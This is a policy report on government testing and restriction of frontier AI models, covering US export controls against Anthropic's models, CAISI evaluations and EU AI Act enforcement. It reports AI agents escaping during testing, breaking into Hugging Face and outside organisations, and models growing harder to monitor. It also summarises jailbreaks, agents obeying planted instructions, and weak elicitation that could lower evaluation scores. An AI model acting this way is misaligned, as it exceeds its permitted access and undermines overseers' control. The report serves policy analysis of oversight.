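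On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His three co-leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, whose officials have the longest experience of testing models. The group has met the companies to follow up on the accord, but Trump did not give it the power to test or block models.

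### Whether a voluntary review stays voluntary

Some lawyers and lobbyists warned that the June review could become compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray argue that a voluntary framework tends to become a "standard of care" once most of an industry follows it. If a model later helped criminals attack a hospital, for example, the hospital's lawyers could ask why the model's developer had skipped a review that every rival accepted. The developer might lose the case, or at least damage its reputation, even if it had broken no rule on testing.

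BGR quote Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice-President JD Vance, as saying there was still a fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory "later". In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) thinks developers were already giving in to informal pressure during the eight weeks when officials were designing the framework, probably because resisting would have been worse for them. Her examples are a two-week restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

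The order creates no duty to take part in testing, no penalty for declining and no power to delay a launch. But its ban on compulsory licensing covers only what officials do under the order's own section on frontier models. Another clause preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, and the export-control action showed that one of those powers could stop a release. A company deciding whether to refuse the NSA has to consider those powers too.

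A developer may also volunteer without any pressure, because it wants experts with secret knowledge to find weaknesses before criminals do, or wants to be able to say that the government has examined its model. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed CAISI's agreements and wants the federal government to lead on frontier testing. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, which suggests that it does not see testing as a burden forced on it.

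The best test of whether the review is voluntary in practice would be a developer that declined it, launched its model on time and suffered no consequences. No such case is publicly known, but that is weak evidence of compulsion, because neither side has to reveal who took part and a company could have refused without the public knowing. For now, refusing looks legally safe but commercially risky, at least for a large developer that wants federal contracts. A small company with no government business has less to lose, but it is also less likely to have a covered model.

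### What secrecy costs

CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still secret and that neither the administration nor the companies had to publish results. If a covered model later helped somebody shut down a power grid, the public would not know whether the NSA had missed the danger, had found it but failed to persuade the developer to act, or had never seen the model, so voters and Congress could not tell whom to blame or what to fix.

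Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The government helps choose the trusted partners that get the best models early, and Ropes & Gray point out that this early access could give them a competitive advantage. If one bank received a model months before another, the second bank would have no published criteria for challenging the decision. Developers are somewhat better off because they can ask the government whether a model is covered, but they may not learn the threshold until they have built the model.

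Some of the secrecy is justified. If the NSA published its benchmark tasks, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn which methods the agency considers most dangerous. The Semafor columnist also defends the secrecy, arguing that there isn't much to hide yet because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. But if the tests are that uncertain, outside experts could help improve them, and people need to know that a completed review doesn't guarantee a model is safe.

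The government could keep the test tasks secret and still publish much of the process. De Mooy compares this with export controls on encryption, where companies could look up the key length that triggered the rules while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She suggests using a public threshold for computing power or capability to decide which models need a review, followed by secret tests. Officials would have to keep updating the threshold, because a developer might design a model to fall just below it. They could also publish how long each review took and whether the developer fixed the problems testers found, without describing an attack.

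The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, has asked the White House to release the framework. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for evidence that others can verify, so that people don't have to rely on faith in institutions. In Congress, the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require more transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

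## When a test finding leads to restrictions on a model

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's most capable models off the market because of a reported flaw in one model's safeguards. It used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of those rules against a particular frontier model. The models returned within three weeks, after Anthropic changed the safeguards and made promises about its future models.

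### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a few organisations in Project Glasswing could use it.

The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release.

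Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. One official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). An Anthropic source said that a caller at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

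In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

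The government reversed the decision in stages:

- 14 June: More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked it to lift the restrictions.
- 18 June: Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.
- 26 June: The Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported.
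- 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide.

Mythos 5 returned first, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. The Commerce Department could control that risk by choosing who got the model. It listed the approved organisations in an annex to its letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public, so its return depended more on its safeguards.

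### How serious the jailbreak was

The government had a strong reason to worry about any flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities, and only its safeguards kept the public from using them. Officials who learn of a flaw can't know at first how much it exposes, and a criminal might find it while experts are still arguing about it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that officials called the controls a last resort.

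Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had released nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities when given the same work. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model. If that is right, barring foreigners from Fable 5 did not keep anything in Amazon's report from them, because they could have got it from Kimi K2.7, which American export controls do not reach.

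This comparison shows that Amazon's report was not evidence that Mythos 5's special abilities had leaked, but the same technique might still have worked on harder and more dangerous requests. Testers would have to try it on a range of serious attacks to find out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's special abilities, but it was judging its own product, and nobody can repeat its tests from a blog post. Its first statement, on 12 June, also mentioned only minor, previously known vulnerabilities and left out the exploit code.

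Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests. That figure covers one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new one. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, in Anthropic's words, "agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

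CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards is awkward for the government, because their weakness was the reason for the ban. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong but still too weak for a model this capable, or it may have formed its favorable view only after the ban. Its written findings, with dates, would show which explanation is correct.

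### Why the government used export controls

Export controls gave the US government a way to act within hours. Congress has not passed a law for recalling an unsafe AI model, and Trump's order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review. Under the export rules, however, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. BIS has regularly used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* argues that the department may have no alternative to private, one-off directives unless the administration accepts broader safety rules for AI.

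Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items at "unacceptable risk" of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation suits a ban on sales to China much better than one covering all foreigners, and Mayer Brown calls its worldwide use unprecedented.

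It is also unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. When a customer in Toronto sends a question over the internet, the model stays on the provider's computers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked this power.

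The department could answer that access to a model gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies use its replies to train their own models, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. An expert can similarly reconstruct a program's source code, slowly and imperfectly, from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States do not cover that version.

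Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But a ban on all foreign use, including for recipes and homework, would make sense only if Anthropic's filters failed to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. On this theory, the ban's legality depends on the same disputed test evidence.

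BIS has not settled these questions since. In November it issued a rule that formally abolished a Biden-era control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also restricts remote access to advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed more authority.

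### Notice, appeal and proof

Anthropic had at most a few hours' notice. Afterwards it could apply for licences through the department's usual website, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, but the directive would stay in force until BIS revised or withdrew it. The export regulations also let a company appeal against BIS's administrative decisions to the under secretary who runs the bureau, in this case Kessler, whose superior had signed the letter. An appeal does not normally suspend the decision.

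Challengers have limited recourse in court because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. They mainly have to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech sued, arguing that the directive went beyond what the statute allows, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

The regulation's test is "unacceptable risk", but it doesn't specify how likely the harm must be or whether anyone must reproduce a finding before the government acts on it. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that BIS did not need their approval to send this kind of letter.

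In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked for much of the missing information, including which technical evaluations supported the decision, whether other models had the same abilities, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the ban.

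Anthropic did more than repair a safeguard before the US lifted its controls. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for its future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to important new models, help from its staff and a significant amount of computing power.

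Kessler told the House committee that other developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the officially voluntary route in the June order. This is about as close as an official has come to saying publicly what might happen to a developer that refuses.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June ban, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking skills. Sacks denied that the ban had any connection with the military dispute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that others thought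 Anthropic had brought the ban on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. None of this proves a motive, but the government could have answered the suspicion more easily if it had applied a published test to every developer.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when it released the model on 26 June to around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* confirms that the company limited the preview at the government's request. The White House cybersecurity and science policy offices had reportedly raised concerns. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* says the administration wanted intelligence agencies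 to look for threats before the model became more widely available.

The general release followed on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that a White House official denied having cleared it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". That was legally correct, since OpenAI had agreed to the delay. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the request came two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's models. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", according to DW.

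A staggered release does far less damage than a recall. Companies that had connected their software to Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, while nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6. A staggered release also gives testers time to investigate before millions of people have the model. However, neither OpenAI nor the White House identified a test result behind the request, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.6 had done something alarming or the government now wanted a delay for every model this capable.

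### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1), comparing them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, as CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* describes. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* gives the main figures:

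- With jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- AI agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.
- DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

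These results led to a warning to customers. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek's safeguards failed far more often than Fable 5's have been shown to, but weak safeguards matter less on a less capable model. Export controls would have been useless in any case, because DeepSeek is Chinese and people around the world had already downloaded its models.

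The evaluation can be criticized as serving trade policy. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for it, and CAISI used the phrase "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. The department that published it also promotes American exports. Two of the four main comparisons, price and popularity, are more useful for selling models than for judging their security. The choice of models is also open to criticism. DeepSeek's R1-0528 dates from May 2025, three months before GPT-5. Because the comparison included no other Chinese models, CAISI could not tell whether the weaknesses were typical of Chinese AI or specific to DeepSeek.

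The security findings are still useful to companies in any country that plan to let a DeepSeek agent read their email. CAISI named the models and reported its measurements, and independent researchers can download the DeepSeek models and run similar tests. Researchers could not check the evidence against Fable 5 this way, although it had much graver consequences for the developer.

### What a fair procedure would need

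Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to stop a release, but it wants a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days before the ban, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism, as quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

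The argument for leaving officials more discretion is that they may face a danger the rules don't cover, or have only hours to respond. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But a law can let officials issue an order immediately and still require someone to check it within days.

Developers would first need to know what triggers a restriction. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS publish technical thresholds in its list of controlled items. A threshold for jailbreaks is harder to write, because testers can probably find some minor way around any model's safeguards. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on four questions: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others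 could find it. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the Fable 5 jailbreak would score low on the first question. The companies would benefit from a lenient scale, so the government could adopt the questions but decide for itself which scores justify a ban.

The evidence should also be reproducible, though it need not be public. The government could give the developer and an independent tester the exact prompts, the version of the model and the number of failed attempts. The tester would then repeat the test on Fable 5 and on weaker models already on sale. An independent tester could probably have made a first check over the weekend, since Anthropic claimed to have confirmed on the day of the ban that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities.

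Finally, the developer needs a way to get the restriction lifted. An emergency order could expire after, say, two weeks unless the department renewed it with a written finding. The order could also specify a test result that would end it, such as an independent tester failing to bypass the new safeguards with the reported technique or close variations. Appeals should go to someone outside the department that issued the order. The government could still ask for early access to future models or a share of the developer's computing power, but it would have to negotiate for them separately and could not keep a repaired model off the market in the meantime.

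## Evaluation as a legal duty in the European Union

European Union law now sets out much of the procedure that was missing when the US government shut down Fable 5. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also had the power to demand information from those developers, test the models itself and order a model off the market. The AI Office, part of the Commission, does most of this work. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions, but there was no public sign that it had used its new powers to test or restrict a model.

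### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. According to the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a systemic risk comes from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on a model. It may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

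Officials can't measure such a risk before anyone has tested the model, so the law starts with computing power. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common estimate multiplies the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) by the tokens in its training data and by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the threshold. With twice as many parameters, it would need 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the presumption would apply. Biden's revoked order used a threshold ten times higher.

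Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can contest the presumption that its model is one. The developer must then show that the model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This gives the developer a reason to want low evaluation scores, and weak elicitation is an easy way to get them. Developers of open-weight models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties, as the news site Arab48 notes.

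### The four duties in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act requires these developers to:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack

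The duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale.

Article 55 does not specify how many times a tester should run a cyber test or which result would be too dangerous. It calls for "standardised protocols", but the field had not yet agreed on what "evaluation" meant when the article was written. Most developers therefore look for the details in the Code of Practice.

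### How the Code of Practice works

Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and campaign groups, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the Code to show that they are meeting their legal duties. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety and security chapter as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

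Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model that took over a small, unguarded network in two genuine runs out of ten, has signed the Code. The developer would start by identifying the model's risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists four that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as harm to democratic processes, and write scenarios showing how each could happen. One scenario for Heron would be a moderately skilled gang attacking small water companies.

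The developer then analyses each risk, partly by evaluating the model. Heron's developer would estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, using the model's two successes and other information, such as how well water companies guard their networks. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), developers will often need the most advanced methods available, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. A set of questions might be enough for a model that can't write working code, but it wouldn't be enough for Heron.

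Next, the developer compares its estimate with its own acceptance criteria. These must divide each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain when the developer would accept the risk at each tier. Heron's developer might put control of an unguarded network in one tier and control of a guarded network in the tier above. It might accept the lower tier only if professional testers cannot get past the safeguards within a week. In the invented case, the testers found a jailbreak after two days, so the developer would have to strengthen the safeguards before launch. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template that any company may copy, includes a section for estimating when future models will reach the higher tiers.

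Finally, the developer sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally by launch day. The report gives the test results and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer does not have to wait for a reply. After launch, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

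The Code's first draft could have given the AI Office a larger role in evaluation. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the draft would have required sufficient independent testing before release and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final version still calls for outside testing but lets developers appoint the evaluators.

### When an outside evaluator must test the model

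A company that has signed the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risk, with two exemptions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises them:

- The model is at least as safe as another that has already been through the process.
- The developer made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator but could not get one.

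The evaluators should get much more access to the model than customers have. Depending on the test, the developer may have to give them the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

Both exemptions leave room for abuse. A developer can argue that its model is "similarly safe" partly because it performs much like the earlier model on benchmarks, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in ways that better elicitation would reveal, which is one reason to hire outside testers. The other exemption addresses a real shortage of evaluators with both the skill and the security to handle an unreleased model. But a developer could worsen that shortage by offering too little time or money, then use it to claim the exemption.

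Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has described external testing as a duty under the AI Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This goes further than the Act's wording, since Article 55 requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it, and the preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Commission could still argue that good evaluation of a very capable model now has to include outsiders, because the Act requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. It would need this argument to impose external testing on a company that had not signed the Code.

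### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that most of the relevant developers have signed. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Mistral's signature is notable because the company had published no safety framework under the Seoul commitments by the end of 2025.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and said the rest, especially the copyright section, was harmful to innovation. It therefore accepted the same testing commitments as OpenAI. No major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

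Meta still has to comply with Article 55, which requires a developer outside the Code to show the Commission that it has "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Meta can choose its own methods, but it has to persuade officials that each one is good enough, whereas a company that has signed the Code can point to a document the Commission has already approved.

### What the Commission can do

| Part of the Act | Power | When the Commission can use it |
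|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | To check that a developer is complying |
| Article 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary and appropriate |
| Article 101 | Fine the developer | For intentional or negligent breaches |

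Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, before it tests a model. The office's powers do not amount to a licensing system, because it has no standing right to examine every new model before launch. Britain's institute may therefore see more unreleased models by asking for access than the AI Office sees by using its legal powers.

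If the Commission decides to test a model, it can demand much deeper access than the British institute normally gets. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets it demand access to source code, the model's weights, the computers the model runs on and any level of access that the developer's own staff have. The Commission sets the deadline and may specify how fast the connection must be, so a developer can't comply by offering a version too slow to test. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see the test questions and train its next model to do well on the same test.

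Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model. The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, and the Commission can make the developer's promises in those talks legally binding.

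Before fining a developer, the Commission must set out its preliminary findings, give the company at least 21 days to answer in writing and provide the documents it cites, with confidential passages removed. Anthropic had no comparable chance to answer the evidence before the American ban. But in an emergency, if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission finds an apparent breach of the law, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. The article that allows this sets no end date for the order and has no provision for a hearing beforehand, so a developer could face some of the problems Anthropic did.

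### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €400 million | €12 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of a company's turnover, and is 3.75% for the smaller company in the table. The Commission can impose less than the maximum.

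Developers can be fined for giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. Refusing to answer in order to hide a bad result can therefore be expensive. But losing European customers could cost a large developer much more than 3% of turnover, so the power to take a model off the market is probably the stronger threat.

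### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's weak position became obvious in May 2026. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos Preview without getting access to the model, which the British institute had already tested. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers began.

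The AI Office said it preferred to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), but it sent its first binding requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, although Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August.

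The Commission sent two sets of requests. In the first, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and how they monitor models after launch. The second, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Some news reports merged the two, giving the impression that the Commission had questioned more than 30 companies about safety.

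The next requests concerned the summer's accidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions, asking how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

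Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, the duty to report incidents will be only as effective as the developers' monitoring, because a company cannot report an attack it has not noticed.

In December the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. These people expected a decision that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law, but it could worsen relations with Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology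 laws to target American companies.

### Whether the law covers accidents during testing

The companies may have a defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption means the Commission has no authority over the escapes. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but that phrase describes a planned trial better than an unplanned escape.

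According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission would likely answer that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 partly supports this view. It requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model, so its drafters evidently expected some risks to appear before launch.

The case would be strongest for a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped from a later test. The developer would clearly have had duties under Article 55, and the escape would be evidence about a risk it should have been assessing. It would be weakest for an experimental model that its developer never sold. If the exemption covers such models completely, the law would leave out some of the most capable systems, since companies often use their strongest models internally for months before release.

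### Who would carry out the Commission's tests

The AI Office has wide legal powers but a fairly small staff. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The British institute has more than a hundred technical experts, who can spend their time on testing because they have no law to enforce. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to Mythos.

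The Commission said in September that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It will need these environments before it can sensibly ask for a model's weights, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. When OpenAI offered access to a model in May, the Commission's spokesman could not say in detail how officials would protect it.

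Contractors can supply some of the missing expertise. The European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a separate contract for evaluating AI agents. Agent evaluation is urgent because the summer's escapes involved agents acting over many steps.

The AI Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which is one of the main grounds for an Article 92 evaluation. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring models and recursive self-improvement. The Commission may appoint panel members to test a model without advertising the job.

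Finding testers who are both skilled and independent may be difficult. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Many of the best evaluators have such contracts, because only the developers can give them unreleased models to test. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, a British evaluator that has tested models for OpenAI. The rule does not automatically exclude people like him, and a strict ban would leave the Commission with less experienced testers. But the regulation lets a company object to an expert, and a company facing a fine would probably do so over such ties.

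### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

The Code lets each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A careless company could define its risk tiers so loosely that its model never reaches the tier that requires stronger safeguards, and still truthfully report that it had followed its own policy. In November the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained in an open letter that the law's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about their evaluation results and the computing power they use.

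Developers reply that the technology changes too fast for regulators to set the details. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could address cyber risks without a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Developers have a commercial interest in keeping their role in shaping these practices, but the British results support their claim about the speed of change. A threshold for cyber skills written into the Act in 2023 could easily have been too low by 2026 to distinguish between frontier models.

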